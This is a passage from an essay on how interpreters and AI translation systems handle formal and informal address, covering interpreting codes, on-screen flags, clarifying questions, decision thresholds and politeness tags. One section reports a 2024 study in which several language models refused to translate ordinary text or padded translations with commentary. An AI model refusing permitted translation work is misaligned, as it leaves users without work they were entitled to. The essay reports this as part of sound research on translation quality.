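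The codes differ on whether the interpreter may add an explanation. The federal courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require the interpreter to preserve the level of language "without explanation". California's manual is a little looser. It counts forms of address among "culturally bound terms", along with kinship terms and the names of foods. If a term has no direct equivalent, the interpreter should usually leave it in the original language and spell it for the record. A Korean witness's *seonsaengnim*, literally "teacher" but also a respectful title for many other adults, would stay in Korean. The interpreter should not approximate or explain the term unless the judge asks. If the word matters, the attorney can ask the witness about it.

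Interpreters in California may step out of their role in a few cases. In some countries, for example, part of the population uses the word for "foot" to mean the whole leg. If further questions don't clear up the confusion, the interpreter may ask the judge for permission to clarify the word. Interpreters then refer to themselves as "the interpreter" so that nobody reading the record mistakes their words for the witness's. The manual urges caution because an interpreter who explains too readily becomes an unofficial expert on the witness's culture.

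Interpreters in clinics have more freedom. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US professional body, also requires them to replicate the speaker's register, style and tone. But under its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), they must alert everyone to any significant cultural misunderstanding. The standards' example is a doctor who tells a patient to take a pill by mouth while the patient is fasting for religious reasons. Interpreters must also tell everyone present whenever they do something other than interpret, including speaking for themselves. The council surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people on a draft, and over 90% of respondents approved of almost every standard.

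The council has since drafted a revision that relies less on strict rules. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* asks interpreters to consider the context and choose whatever is likely to produce the best outcome. Its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* says a final version is still to come. *Accuracy and Completeness*, part of the same draft, is more explicit about register and says interpreters should include the information a speaker conveys through the level of formality.

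NCIHC's draft *Supplements* also suggests that interpreters who paraphrase a term with no equivalent should ask themselves whether they told the *speaker* how they had expressed it. This matters when the other language forces a choice. An English speaker whose "you" became *tu* has addressed someone informally in French without knowing it, and is the person most entitled to be told.

Courts and clinics have different rules for interpreters for practical reasons. A court keeps a record and has attorneys whose job is to ask follow-up questions, so an interpreter can stay silent and rely on someone else to notice a problem. A patient and a doctor have only the interpreter. The user of a translation app is in the patient's position, or a worse one, since nobody in the room speaks both languages. The clinic's rule therefore seems the better model for everyday AI translation, and the court's for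 transcripts and evidence.

Following the rules does not guarantee that listeners understand, either. *Who is 'you'?*, a study of interpreted court proceedings in New York City, found that interpreters chose forms of address mainly to suit the institution's norms. Listeners expected something else, because they used politeness to tell whether a remark was addressed to them or they were only overhearing it. A note explaining the polite form as a sign of respect would not have cleared up their confusion.

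### Lessons for machines

The U.S. Courts distinguish court interpreters from conference interpreters, who often make necessary adjustments to a speech. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, takes conference interpreters as its model. It reviews the research on interpreting for lessons that could apply to speech translation systems.

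Their central rule is that an interpreter should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the other language. The interpreter must convey deliberate rudeness unchanged, but may soften a remark that the speaker regrets at once. When a speaker refers to something the audience doesn't know, the interpreter can translate literally, use a local equivalent or explain. Explaining is often best, provided the interpreter adds just enough detail to make the speaker's intention clear without distracting from the point.

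Interpreters who are unsure of a minor detail use a simpler or more general expression. If they are unsure of something important, they ask the speaker, and if they can't ask, they admit that they don't know. If this keeps happening, they warn the audience or refuse to continue until conditions improve. For forms of address, the general expression is often plain "you", which is harmless when a shop assistant says *vous*. But plain "you" is the wrong choice when a business partner may be breaking off relations, and the system should then say what it is unsure of.

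A device can show a note on the screen while the translated speech continues, whereas an interpreter has to stop interpreting to explain. Sperber and colleagues also wonder whether people would accept the same silent corrections from a machine as from a person, or would want to see them on the screen.

The paper reports no tests of these ideas. It draws on conference interpreting, where one person usually speaks to many, and mostly leaves aside dialogue, where two people address each other and *tu* and *vous* matter most. It suggests that the hardest part may be knowing when to apply a technique, which only skilled human interpreters currently do well. This is a fair warning about flags, because any system can write a note about Korean honorifics, but it is hard to leave out the useless notes.

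### What a flag can look like

An app can show a flag in several ways. In the examples below, someone translates "Can you send it today?" into French, except in the second row, where the French sentence is the original.

| Form | Example | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Note after the text | "This uses the polite *vous*. To a friend, write *Peux-tu l'envoyer aujourd'hui ?*" | someone about to send one message |
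| Gloss inside the text | "Can you (polite) send it today?" | a learner, or a lawyer checking a translation against the original |
| Alternatives with explanations | *Pouvez-vous l'envoyer aujourd'hui ?* (to a client or stranger); *Peux-tu l'envoyer aujourd'hui ?* (to a friend or relative) | a writer who knows the relationship |
| Explanation on request | a button that opens the reasons for the choice | a reader who already suspects something |

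Alternatives should go to the person writing the message, not the person receiving it. California's manual explains why in another context. If a witness uses one word for eyeglasses and the interpreter says "eyeglasses or spectacles", a confident answer sounds hesitant. Similarly, a French client who received both versions of the question would think the sender couldn't decide how to treat them.

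In 2026 Google moved its translation app towards alternatives and explanations on request. In January, Android Authority's *Google Translate wants to give you more control with alternative translations* (2026) reported signs of an unreleased feature that might offer different levels of formality. PhoneArena's *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward* described three versions of the same sentence, with choices such as casual or formal and a male or female listener. Google announced the feature on February 26. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, its product manager, Sheets (2026), says the app offers alternatives with tips on when and why to use each one. An "understand" button gives an overview of the nuances, and an "ask" button takes questions about the user's own situation. The feature was available first in the United States and India.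 By mid-September a version of the app that uses Google's Gemini models had reached Android phones in Japan. In *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, 石井 (2026) found that it had a setting for switching between an "advanced" model and the "classic" one.

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT Translate, a separate translation page that looks much like Google's. Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* reports that users can say how the text should sound or pick a preset, such as business formal. Clicking a preset does not change the translation on the page. As Neowin noted, it opens the full ChatGPT with the request already filled in. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate* took this as a sign that the tool is mainly a gateway to the chatbot.

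These features mostly help writers. Someone who wants to sound polite in Hindi can now get several versions and an explanation of how they differ. The British buyer would gain less, because the courteous English would give them no reason to tap "understand", and a preset for business formality changes how the English sounds without showing how the Korean sounded.

### One message, two flags

Suppose the Korean supplier used to write *Oneul-kkaji ipgeumhae juseyo*, "Please make the payment by today", in the everyday polite style. After the dispute, the supplier writes *Geumil-kkaji ipgeumhayeo jusigi baramnida*. The request is the same, and a translation system may well produce the same English, but the new message uses a more official word for "today" and the wording of a formal notice.

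A bad flag might read:

> Korean culture places great importance on hierarchy. The sender has used honorific language to show deep respect for you, which English cannot express.

A better one would be:

> The sender's earlier emails used an everyday polite style, but this one is worded like an official notice. The sender may be annoyed, or this may be a standard payment reminder.

The first sentence of the bad flag is about Korea, not the email. The second is misleading because a buyer who believed it would think that relations had improved. Both of the supplier's messages honour the buyer with the same *-si-* (part of *juseyo*), so the respect has not increased.

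The better flag compares the supplier's message with the supplier's earlier emails. Formal endings are ordinary in Korean business letters, so without those emails there would be nothing to flag. It also leaves room for an innocent explanation, because the study of natural speech found that Korean speakers often alternate between the polite and deferential endings with the same listener. A careful translator could show part of the change in the English, for example with "We request payment by the end of today". But the buyer would notice the stiffness only if the earlier translations had been relaxed, and would still have to guess whether it came from the supplier or the software.

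### The trouble with notes

Notes interrupt the user. Court interpreters must be as unobtrusive as possible, and conference interpreters keep their explanations short for the same reason. If a system flagged every *vous*, users would soon stop reading the flags. The draft health-care code offers a test that would remove most of them. Interpreters should ask whether the people involved could resolve the matter themselves if the interpreter carried on. A tourist reading a translated menu has nothing to resolve. Whether a note is worth the interruption depends on how likely the user is to act differently after reading it.

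It is harder to say how readers react to the notes that remain. Sperber and colleagues call for user studies of choices like these and warn against relying on what users say they want. In a 1994 study by Miriam Shlesinger, listeners expressed no particular preference for natural intonation in interpreted speech, but it noticeably improved their comprehension in tests. Readers who find notes annoying might still make fewer mistakes with them, so a useful study would have to measure what people did with the translated message as well as whether they liked the note.

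Users may also paste a note into the message by accident, and a program that feeds translations straight into a website or subtitle file will include it. Some of the best evidence on how often models add such material is now two years old. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the output of eight general-purpose language models in eight language pairs for WMT 2024, an annual comparison of translation systems. Several models refused to translate, explained their choices, or offered multiple versions with hints about when each would fit. Multiple versions made up 83% of the cases with commentary. The main trigger was a short input with too little context, which is also when a translator has to guess between *tu* and *vous*.

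Standard scoring treated all of this as error. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which added the most, ranked in the top group for only two of the eight languages on an automatic metric. After the researchers removed every segment where any model had refused or commented, fewer than 13% of the total, it ranked in the top group for six. Human annotators had also penalised it, often marking the extra text as additions, omissions or failures to translate. After the removal, its German error score fell from 2.20 to 1.36, while the score of GPT-4, which almost never commented, stayed at about 1.6. Some of the removed segments were refusals, which are failures, so these figures overstate the penalty for harmless notes.

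Briakou and colleagues found that telling a model to output only the translation worked quite well. That solves the scoring problem, but it removes useful notes along with the other commentary. They also suggested a structured output that separates commentary and alternatives from the translation, and scoring methods that take context into account.

The models in that study are long out of date, and Google's app now looks much more like the structured option. In 2024, annotators could mark it as an error when a model gave several versions with hints on when to use them, but in February 2026 Google was advertising this as a feature. Because the app puts its explanations behind buttons, a user is less likely to copy one into an email by mistake. The risk is greater in a chatbot, where the translation and the comments can arrive in a single reply, and ChatGPT Translate sends users to a chatbot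 when they want to adjust the tone. A chatbot could reduce the risk by putting the translation in a separate box with its own copy button.

A note can also stereotype the people it describes, as the bad Korean flag does. General statements about a language often don't apply to the person who wrote the message. A note saying that *usted* marks distance would be false for a Costa Rican wife writing to her husband, and a note about the Japanese devotion to honorifics would seem wrong to the many young Japanese people who say they can't use them properly. Venuti and Appiah wanted readers to take foreign texts more seriously, but a stock remark about hierarchy encourages readers to interpret every polite sentence the same way.

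The draft health-care code also has a sensible standard for this, which is that information an interpreter shares should be relevant, objective and verifiable. "The sender's earlier emails used an everyday polite style" meets it, because anyone who reads Korean can check the emails. A general claim such as "Korean culture places great importance on hierarchy" does not, and it would not help the buyer decide what to write back. The NCIHC commentary also describes a surgeon who was brusque to the point of rudeness. The interpreter conveyed the tone and later asked the patient whether to say anything to the surgeon about it, which left the patient to decide how much the rudeness mattered. The patient said no, because what mattered in a surgeon was skill.

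## Position three: ask the user

The interpreter in the surgeon's clinic asked the patient one question and acted on the answer. A translation system can do the same before it translates. If a user wants to translate "Can you send it today?" into French, the system can ask "Are you writing to a friend or to a client?" and then choose between *tu* and *vous*.

### Who knows the answer

A user who types "Can you send it today?" knows whether the message is going to a sister or a supplier, but the system has only those five words. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that no amount of model capability can resolve a request that leaves out what the user wants, such as "book a flight to London" with no budget or departure time. Similarly, a better model would guess the register correctly more often, but it would still be guessing.

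Many senders don't mention the relationship unprompted, and *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (Pilault, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Someone who speaks only English may not know that some other languages have formal and informal versions of "you". They may also be unable to choose between finished translations, but they can easily answer a simple, specific question about the message.

Asking also weakens the objection that the system makes a social decision for the user. If the user says the recipient is "a friend", the choice of *tu* is at least partly the user's own.

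All of this applies only to forced choices, because asking a question can't restore a distinction that the target language lacks. When the system translates the Korean supplier's message into English, it already has the information about formality from the verb ending and vocabulary. English has no equivalent forms to express it, and the British buyer's answer can't change that. The system could ask whether the buyer wants to hear about changes in formality, but if the buyer says yes, the system would still have to flag them.

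The buyer can't interpret the change either. Asking "Is the supplier annoyed with you?" wouldn't help, because the buyer wants to know the same thing. The supplier could answer, but isn't using the app and may have chosen the official wording to avoid saying they were annoyed.

Recipients can sometimes settle a forced choice. A French employee who translates an English email from a close colleague knows that the two of them say *tu*. If the email comes from a stranger at head office, the employee knows little more than the system does, and their answer will reflect how they want to be addressed, which may differ from how the writer would have addressed them. Someone watching a subtitled film would not know which form to choose.

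### A question the user can answer

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clarified request to have a single answer and to keep the meaning of the original. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" is ambiguous because there are several adaptations, and specifying the 1967 film gives it a single answer. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has a single answer, but it is a different question.

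The question "Formal or informal?" more or less meets the first condition for French, but not for Korean, where *Eodi gayo?*, *Eodi gaseyo?* and *Eodi gasimnikka?* would all sound formal to an English speaker. A Japanese translation of a message about Professor Tanaka may also depend on whether Tanaka belongs to the speaker's side or the listener's. The system would therefore have to ask more questions, or more specific ones, for languages with more complicated grammar.

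Asking about the relationship is usually better than asking which form to use. A manager who speaks only English can't say which Korean speech level to use, but can say "She's older than me and we've met once." The system then has to know how people in that community choose a form based on such facts. People address a friend as *tu* in Paris but might use *usted* in highland Colombia.

Asking about the form also puts the second condition at risk. A user asked "How polite should this be?" may well say "very", since few people want to be rude, and the French could then be more deferential than the English. Asking "Who is it for?" is less likely to make people change their own message.

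### Asking before translating

Pilault and colleagues tested the idea on formality, using a second language model in place of the human. They took 1,000 English subtitle lines containing "you" for each of four target languages. One example is "The closer you can get to him, the better." In the film the speaker calls the listener "Master Jedi", so the French needs *vous*.

The model was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM first read the line and eight worked examples, then wrote a question about whatever was ambiguous in the line. A second copy of PaLM played the user and answered the question from the surrounding dialogue. The first copy then translated the line using the question and answer.

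The researchers compared this with Google Translate, PaLM given the line alone, and PaLM given the line and its surrounding dialogue. A rule-based program checked whether each translation had the right level of formality.

| Target language | Google Translate | PaLM, line alone | PaLM, with dialogue | PaLM, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| French | 58% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
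| German | 53% | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Japanese | 50% | 61% | 60% | 67% |

Asking questions also reduced the tendency to translate too formally. In the French and Spanish data, 49% of the lines should have been formal, but Google Translate made 66% formal and PaLM on its own made 61% formal. With questions, the share fell to 54%.

Asking helped only a little. PaLM chose the wrong level of formality for 37% of the French lines without asking and for 28% after getting an answer, so asking repaired about a quarter of its errors. In Spanish it repaired only about 13%. Sometimes PaLM asked the wrong question. Given "But I swear to you it wasn't me", it asked what "it" referred to, which didn't affect the translation, instead of asking about formality. Most failures, though, happened because the simulated user gave a wrong answer. A human sender would presumably make that mistake less often, so the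 table may understate how much asking can help.

However, the question-and-answer method beat the version of PaLM that had all the dialogue, although the simulated user knew nothing that wasn't in that dialogue. The advantage over that version must therefore have come from deciding the formality in a separate step before translating, which a system can do without interrupting the user. The advantage also depended on model size, since asking brought no clear benefit for formality in versions of PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters. PaLM is now several generations old, and a current model may well take the separate step unprompted.

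The experiment is therefore less direct evidence for asking users than it first appears. It shows that a model can choose the right French pronoun more often when it is told about the relationship than when it has to guess, and a system needs that ability to use any answer. It doesn't show how real users would respond, and PaLM asked about every line, which no user would put up with.

### Deciding when to ask

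*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes errors a model makes because it lacks knowledge from errors it makes because the user's intention is unclear. Asking the user helps only with the second kind. A system that has never learned the Korean deferential ending still can't use it after finding out that the email is for a chairman.

Their method, Intent-Sim, tries to measure how open the intention is:

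1. The model writes the clarifying question it would ask.
2. It answers that question itself ten times, as ten different users might.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. With *p* as the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the groups.

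For "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated users meant a car and 40% meant a storage chest. The entropy of that split is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. On a question about how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston "has", they split 80 to 20 between awards and nominations, or 0.72 bits. If nine out of ten simulated senders of "Can you send it today?" were writing to a client, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The system would then ask about the trunk first and the email last.

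To test this, Zhang and Choi let each method ask about only 10, 20 or 30% of the inputs. Choosing those inputs at random would on average give the same percentage of the improvement that comes from asking every time. In question answering with GPT-3, Intent-Sim achieved 49% of that improvement by asking about 30% of the inputs.

In translation, Intent-Sim earned 24% with the same budget, worse than random. AUROC measures the chance that a method ranks a case where a question would help above one where it wouldn't. Random ranking scores 0.5. On translation, Intent-Sim scored 0.512, and no rival method scored above 0.547.

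GPT-3 preferred the intended French translation of an ambiguous sentence 50% of the time without a clarification and 85.8% of the time with one. The 50% follows from the design, which paired every sentence with two equally likely meanings. So the model could use an answer but couldn't identify when it needed one. The translation test covered only words with several meanings, such as "trunk", so 0.512 is not a score for *tu* and *vous*. Still, it is a poor result on what looks like an easier problem, because a word like "trunk" is at least an ambiguity a model can detect.

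### Models that are sure when they shouldn't be

Methods like Intent-Sim depend on a model being uncertain when the source is ambiguous. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether this holds for gender. Gender resembles the T-V distinction here, because translating "mechanic" into Spanish requires choosing a gender, just as translating "you" requires choosing a level of formality.

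The researchers used English sentences in sets of three, such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "he" or "they". Only "they" leaves the mechanic's gender open. For each sentence, the researchers drew 128 translations from a model and measured how much these varied in meaning. A well-behaved model's translations should vary more when the English has "they".

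All six Spanish and French models tested were more uncertain when the gender was clear than when it was open. OPUS-MT, a widely used system, had an uncertainty score of 1.79 into French when the gender was clear and 1.43 when it was open. Into Spanish, the scores were 1.23 and 1.12. All three Ukrainian models and two of the three Russian ones were more uncertain when the gender was open, as they should be, although their translations were worse overall. In the repair example, OPUS-MT produced only masculine forms of "mechanic" for "they" in all four languages.

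The likely reason is that the model leans towards a masculine mechanic, so its translations vary when "she" contradicts that but not when the pronoun is "they". Forms of address could work in the same way. A model that leans towards *vous* in short business-like requests might vary its translations of "Can you send it today, love?", where "love" already points to *tu*, but consistently use *vous* for "Can you send it today?", where asking the user would be useful.

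These were dedicated translation models, much smaller than today's language models, but newer systems don't seem to have solved the problem. *ConGA* (2026) tested two of them on English text that didn't specify a person's gender, and both defaulted to the masculine with high confidence. Longer reasoning may not help either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased.

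Forms of address provide another signal that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Translating English "you" into French requires a choice between *tu* and *vous*, and a program can detect that from the two languages alone. This would catch nearly every case, including the thousands where *vous* is obviously right, so the system would still need a way to decide which ones are worth asking the user about.

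### Unnecessary questions

The translation company DeepL sells a feature called Clarify that asks such questions. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes how the feature learned from examples of good questions. The company's language experts collected questions the feature could ask, many of them about gender and others about formality or words with several meanings. The team then trained the models on a large number of texts to recognise when a question was needed.

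Early prototypes of Clarify asked some questions they shouldn't have and missed others. Product designer Freddie Sukprasong says one of the big challenges was not overwhelming people, because Clarify can find something to ask about almost anything. It can ask about idioms, abbreviations, the names of local newspapers and whether the day or the month comes first in a date. Engineer Simon Lenz says the easy option would have been to translate the whole text and then ask everything at once, which people don't want for a long document. Clarify groups its questions so it doesn't keep asking whether the same lawyer is a man or a woman.

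Grouping should work even better for forms of address. A contract may mention six lawyers, but a letter usually has one reader, so one answer covers every "you" in it.

Delay was the other problem. The first prototypes took 20 seconds to produce their questions, and the released version takes about two. Sukprasong says customers have reported that Clarify gives them confidence and control, but DeepL's account has no figures on how often people answer the questions or how many mistakes the answers prevent.

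One of the few reports on how people use such tools is discouraging. The developers of an English–Japanese translation program put considerable effort into letting users mark the structure of a sentence or choose between Japanese wordings. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) reports that these tools worked but that people rarely used them and overwhelmingly preferred fully automatic translation, even when it was imperfect.

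Those tools required more from users than Clarify does. Someone who needs an English–Japanese translator will probably struggle to pick the best Japanese wording, but can say who the letter is for. Users also had to open the tools themselves, whereas Clarify shows them its questions. The report is still a warning that people who say they want control over a translation may not spend any time using it.

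People don't seem to ask each other about ambiguity very often either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at pairs in which an architect gives instructions and a builder places blocks. The builders asked questions, but rarely about ambiguous wording. Unresolved ambiguities sometimes caused trouble later and had to be cleared up then. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's choice between asking and acting as a trade-off between how unsure they are and how bad a mistake would be. On that account, a builder who can move a block back has little reason to ask where it goes.

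### What a question is worth

Dong and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule for AI systems. The system estimates how well things will go if it acts now, and how well they will go on average if it asks first and gets an answer. The difference is the value of the information. If that value outweighs the user's time and effort in answering, the system asks, and otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They varied the stakes, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task. One alternative asked the user whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. That method doesn't account for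 the stakes, so it would treat a birthday message and a letter to a judge the same way.

The same reasoning can compare silence, a flag and a question for a forced choice. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. Let *p* be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, and suppose that:

- a wrong form costs the user 20 points;
- a flag costs 0.5 points to read and leads the user to repair 70% of wrong forms;
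- a question costs 2 points to read and answer and prevents 90% of wrong forms.

The expected loss is then 20*p* if the system stays silent. If it adds a flag, the expected loss is 0.5 plus the loss from the 30% of errors that remain, or 0.5 + 6*p*. If it asks the user, the expected loss is 2 + 2*p*.

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Silence | Flag | Question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 2.04 | silence |
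| 10% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 2.20 | flag |
| 25% | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | flag |
| 45% | 9.00 | 3.20 | 2.90 | question |

Silence is the best option while *p* is below about 3.6%, a flag is best from there up to 37.5%, and a question is best above that. In a language with two forms, *p* can't exceed 50%, because if the best guess were wrong more than half the time, the other form would be the better guess, so a question is best only between 37.5% and 50%. With the three Hindi forms, *p* can reach two thirds.

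The severity of a mistake matters as much as its likelihood. If the penalty for a wrong form is only 5 points, asking is never the best option, because a flag has a lower total penalty than a question even when the guess is certain to be wrong. If the penalty is 100, asking has the lowest total penalty once *p* passes 7.5%. How much harm a wrong pronoun does is an empirical question, but an insulting *tū* to a father-in-law is clearly far worse than a slightly stiff email to a friend.

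The 90% is the most doubtful figure. In Pilault and colleagues' study, asking a question repaired at most a quarter of PaLM's errors, and at that rate a flag would always be better than a question. Newer models surely do better, but *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that in question answering the main difficulty still comes after the clarification, when the model has to give the right answer. A flag avoids some of this risk if it includes the alternative sentence, ready to copy.

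The 70% depends on whether the user can still change the message. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this in REVOIR, their version of the value-of-information rule. When simulated users could correct the system after it acted, asking was often no better under the rule than acting and waiting for a correction. Users can correct a translation that they read before sending, but in live speech the other person hears the *tu* before anyone can correct it. If a spoken system can't show a flag in time, the choice is between silence and a question, and with the figures above, asking is better once *p* is over 11%.

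Asking more questions doesn't always give better results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested household planning, where an assistant has to work out what a user likes. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also did about 6% better than a system that always asked. These users were simulated too, so the test can't show whether real users would tire of the questions.

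Memory could change the calculation most, because a question that looks fussy for one email is sensible at the start of a long correspondence. Suppose the user will send twenty messages to the same person, and the system remembers the answer to its question. The 2 points for asking count only once, while a wrong form would do harm in every message. If the system also shows the flag only once and remembers any correction, the threshold at which asking becomes the best option falls from 37.5% to a twentieth of that, or about 1.9%.

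### What the laboratories tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The blogger Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this guideline from the February 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." An assistant following it could write *Pouvez-vous l'envoyer aujourd'hui ?* and add that it assumed the recipient was a client, or it could ask first who the recipient was.

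The October 2025 version says more about the choice for assistants that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. This is close to the reasoning about cost above, but OpenAI doesn't quantify it.

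OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has stated no preference. Defaults for tone and style can change with hints in the conversation, whereas defaults such as truthfulness change only with an explicit instruction. A pronoun in somebody else's email doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is a matter of tone but a wrong *tu* reaches a third person who never saw the conversation.

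OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, and a default on following relevant social norms. Both additions are relevant to forms of address, because memory can make it unnecessary to ask the user, and the choice between *tu* and *vous* often depends on a social norm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

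Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic wants its model Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might have written. Such a document could discuss the considerations behind the 37.5% threshold, but a fixed threshold would be out of place in it.

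Neither approach specifies how often a translation assistant should stop to ask, and the answer depends on whether the assistant also sends messages. If it only drafts the French email, the user can read the note about *vous* and change the pronoun. If it also sends the email, any question about the pronoun has to come before sending, because otherwise the client will be the first to notice a wrong *tu*.

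## Position four: settle the register in advance

An assistant that writes and sends emails on its own can't stop to ask about every pronoun. Its user can tell it once, beforehand, to use *vous* with clients and *tu* with colleagues. Companies already do this. A telephone maker, for example, decides that its Swedish manuals will use *du*, so translators don't have to choose each time.

One line in a style guide might have kept Künzli's student from spelling *Ni* two ways and given his revisers a reason to change it. A written rule also partly answers the objection raised at the Seoul summit, because someone is responsible for it. A reader who dislikes a company's use of *du* can complain to the company.

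Deciding early also takes little effort. A setting works like a remembered answer to a question, except that the user gives the answer before the first message.

### The purpose of a translation

The main argument for settling the register in advance is skopos theory, named after the Greek word for purpose. Hans Vermeer proposed it in Germany in 1978, and he and Reiß built a general theory of translation on it in a 1984 book. Vermeer started by asking what the client wanted the translation for, whereas Nida had started from the original's effect on its readers.

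According to Schäffner's encyclopedia entry *Skopos theory*, Vermeer's main rule is that a translation depends on its purpose, which somebody has to define before the work can begin. Two lower-ranking rules require that readers can make sense of the translation given what they already know, and that it keeps some relationship to the source text. The purpose determines how close that relationship should be, so no text has a single correct translation. According to *Text Typology and Skopos Theory*, Vermeer treats equivalence with the source as an exception, which arises when the client's instructions require it. A French *vous* therefore doesn't settle which pronoun to use in Swedish, and the translator has to know who will read the Swedish text and why.

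The brief supplies this information. In *Defining Translation Functions*, Nord compares the translator to a barrister, who receives instructions and is then free, as the expert, to decide how to carry them out. She wants the brief to cover the readers, the time and place of reading, the medium and the reason for the text. In her example, a Spanish estate agent wants to use a free folder to sell seaside apartments to foreign holidaymakers. The readers are already in the town, seem to like Spain and have enough money to buy a home abroad.

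Nord's brief nearly settles which German pronoun to use, though she doesn't discuss pronouns here. A firm asking well-off adult strangers for a large sum would normally use *Sie*. If the same agent were selling surfing lessons to teenagers, *du* would be the obvious choice, even if the Spanish used the same form of address in both folders.

Nord also separates instrumental translations, which work as texts in their own right, from documentary ones, which inform the reader about a foreign text. The holiday folder is instrumental. The British buyer with the offended Korean supplier needs something closer to a documentary translation, and could ask in advance for a note whenever the supplier's style changes. A brief can therefore settle when to add a note as well as which form to use.

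Critics of skopos theory argue that every translation should be judged against its source text, whatever the client wants. Newmark thought the theory undermined the source text's authority, and others doubted that a novel has a purpose anyone could write down. Schäffner gives the reply that faithfulness to the source is itself a legitimate purpose. This answers the charge that the theory always favours free translation, but the client still decides how faithful the translation should be. If a client wanted a rude letter made courteous, the skopos rule would hardly prevent it.

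Nord concedes that professionals often don't feel the need for a detailed brief, because they know from experience what a particular kind of client usually wants. Trainees lack that experience, so she thinks each of their tasks should come with a detailed brief. A translation system is more like a trainee in this respect. It may have processed millions of business letters, but it lacks information about how this firm talks to its customers.

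### Politeness tags and the data behind them

Rule-based translation programs had politeness options in the 1990s. Neural systems, which learn from example translations, needed another method. *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) used 5.58 million pairs of English and German film subtitles. A program labelled each German sentence as polite if it contained a form of *Sie*, as informal if it contained a form of *du* or an informal command, and as neutral otherwise.

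The researchers then added a T or V marker to the end of about half the labelled English sentences, so that the model learned to associate each marker with the matching German forms. They left the rest unmarked so that the model could also translate without a marker. They also gave about half the neutral sentences a random marker, which taught the model to ignore the marker when nobody was being addressed. A user could then choose one setting for a whole document.

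On 2,000 subtitle lines containing "you", the model produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 informal ones without a marker, 1,728 polite ones with the polite marker, and 1,831 informal ones with the informal marker. Strong clues in the English sometimes overrode the marker, as when "You foolish boy" became *Du dummer Junge* on the polite setting.

A similar marker worked for Korean, though less well. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) reports that 70 to 80% of translations in a small test had the right level of politeness. Changing the politeness setting left the meaning exactly the same in 43 of 50 sentences, but altered it in the other seven.

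People also found ways to control register in systems that had no setting for it. Garcia and Firat (2022), in *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, put "Your majesty:" in front of English sentences to push Google Translate towards formal pronouns, then deleted the translated phrase. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023) set the formality of German output by showing a model example translations in the desired register.

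To compare such methods, researchers needed sentences with both formal and informal translations. *CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) collected English sentences from written chats, telephone conversations and simulated customer service calls. Professional translators wrote a formal version of each one in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Hindi or Japanese, then edited it into an informal version with as few changes as possible. They also marked the words that conveyed the formality. Each language has 600 test sentences and 400 for training, except Japanese, which has 1,000 for training.

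The marked words make automatic scoring possible. For "Could you provide your first name please?", a German output counts as formal if it contains a marked word from the formal version, such as *Sie*, and none from the informal version, such as *du*. It counts as informal if the reverse is true. Outputs that fit neither description are excluded. The score, called matched accuracy, is the share of the remaining outputs that have the requested register.

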